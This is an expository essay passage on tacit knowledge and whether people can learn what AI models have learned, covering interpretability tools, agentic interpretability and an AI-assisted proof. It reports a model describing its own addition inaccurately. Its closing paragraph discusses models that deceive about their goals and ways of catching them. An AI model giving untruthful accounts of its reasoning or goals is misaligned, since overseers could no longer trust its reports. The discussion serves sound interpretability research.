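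### Knowledge without a short statement

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing that* something is the case from *knowing how* to do something. He denied that a skill consists in following known rules. If a person had to consult a rule before doing anything intelligently, they would need another rule for consulting the first one well, and so on, and could never begin.

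Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called the knowledge behind such skills *tacit*, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the right curve has a radius of

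v² / (g × tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the curve has to be four times as tight. Few cyclists know this formula, and nobody has learned to ride by studying it.

The rule for riding a bicycle is short, but it is no substitute for practice. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves solved more puzzles afterwards, even though nobody has a rule to give them. A chess player can win more games with just a better feel for sacrifices, but the lack of a rule is a serious problem for a physicist, who has to convince other physicists even when a hunch is reliable.

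Sometimes the statement exists but is far too long for a person to read. At the highest rate measured for memorisation, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. That would fill about 8 billion words of English, which good models compress to about 0.6 bits per byte. Someone reading for eight hours every day would need about 150 years to finish. A shorter version would have to leave out most of the details, and those may be what matters if the model's advantage over people comes from thousands of weak cues.

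In other cases, knowledge seems to need a long statement only because a concept is missing. The relation between a knot's signature and its geometry fits on one line now that mathematicians have invented the natural slope. Before that, they knew that three inputs were important to a network but had no simple way to say how those inputs combined. It is hard to tell in advance whether knowledge can't be summarised or just lacks a good concept, so a failure to summarise what a network has learned doesn't show that no summary exists.

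*MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a magazine article, reports that Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't follow. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and worries about solutions that never become understandable. Physics aims to understand things from first principles, and a correct answer that nobody understands wouldn't achieve that. There may already be an example. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") reports that an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, and that nobody understands why it works. Physicists can inspect such a design, but inspecting it hasn't been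 enough to explain its success.

Krenn still thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has a similar answer based on teaching. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best from tasks in what he called the *zone of proximal development*, slightly beyond what they can do alone but within reach with guidance. A concept that is too hard to explain all at once might therefore be teachable in steps.

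Stepwise teaching is plausible for a skill like chess, where a puzzle has a right answer and learners see at once whether they got it right. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Stepwise teaching also works only if the knowledge can be divided into steps small enough for people to learn, and a judgment based on ten thousand faint cues in an X-ray may not divide that way.

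### Asking the model instead

A language model can sometimes just write down what it has found. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 with a research system running on an Anthropic model. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

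Nobody had to read activations to get this knowledge, because it came as a proof, the form mathematicians prefer. The proof shows that the theorem is true and why, but not how to find such proofs. That skill stays in the model's weights, just as a human mathematician's skill isn't contained in the proofs they write.

Kim and colleagues want to use conversation for that kind of knowledge as well. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative in teaching, like the chess teacher they imagined. Over many exchanges, it adapts its explanations to a particular person, who forms a better picture of the model. Kim and colleagues admit that this is difficult to evaluate. The learner's replies are part of the method, so two people will have different conversations, and researchers can't easily repeat one with a single change.

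Existing words may not fit a model's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new ones. The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent this word, until the model responds to it as intended. One invented word let users control the length of answers and another made answers more varied, but people already had both of these ideas. Kim and colleagues give a more ambitious example, a word that would mean "good" by the model's own standard. A person could use it in a request, compare the results with ordinary good answers, and ask the model to explain the difference. The explanation would also need testing, for example by checking whether someone who has read it can predict which answers the model will call good.

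Many of the models in which scientists hope to find something new can't hold a conversation. An orbit network outputs positions, and a protein network outputs structures. Researchers can still test these models by changing the inputs, as the antibiotics team did when it cut pieces off molecules, but the researchers have to think of the changes themselves.

Models that do use language can't always report how they arrived at an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do. But in its activations, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and learned to do addition separately. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues add that many plausible stories can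 fit the same behavior after the fact, so being convincing is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no benefit from interpretability in a large test. They collected odd behaviors from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to look for the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B said that a short program for picking a random number returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

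They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. It did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the effect, but rarely the link between them. Among edits that changed the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal connection in only 0.6 percent of cases.

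This result is discouraging for tools that had helped in tests with planted secrets. However, Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, since a tool that could change them might have run the experiment itself. A capable reader can also guess many causes of everyday behavior from the text, which would be much harder with a concept that no reader has. The same study gives some reason to hope that asking the models can work. After training on the results of such edits, models became substantially better at predicting how an edit would affect their own answers, including on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave mixed results.

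Finally, a model may know the answer and not give it truthfully. This hardly matters in mathematics, because Lean rejects a false proof regardless of why it was written, but it matters a great deal for claims that people can't check, such as a model's account of its own goals. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and for high-stakes uses they recommend methods that inspect the model's internals. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while switching parts of it off or amplifying them, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A model that was lying would then have to keep its story consistent with changes it had not chosen.
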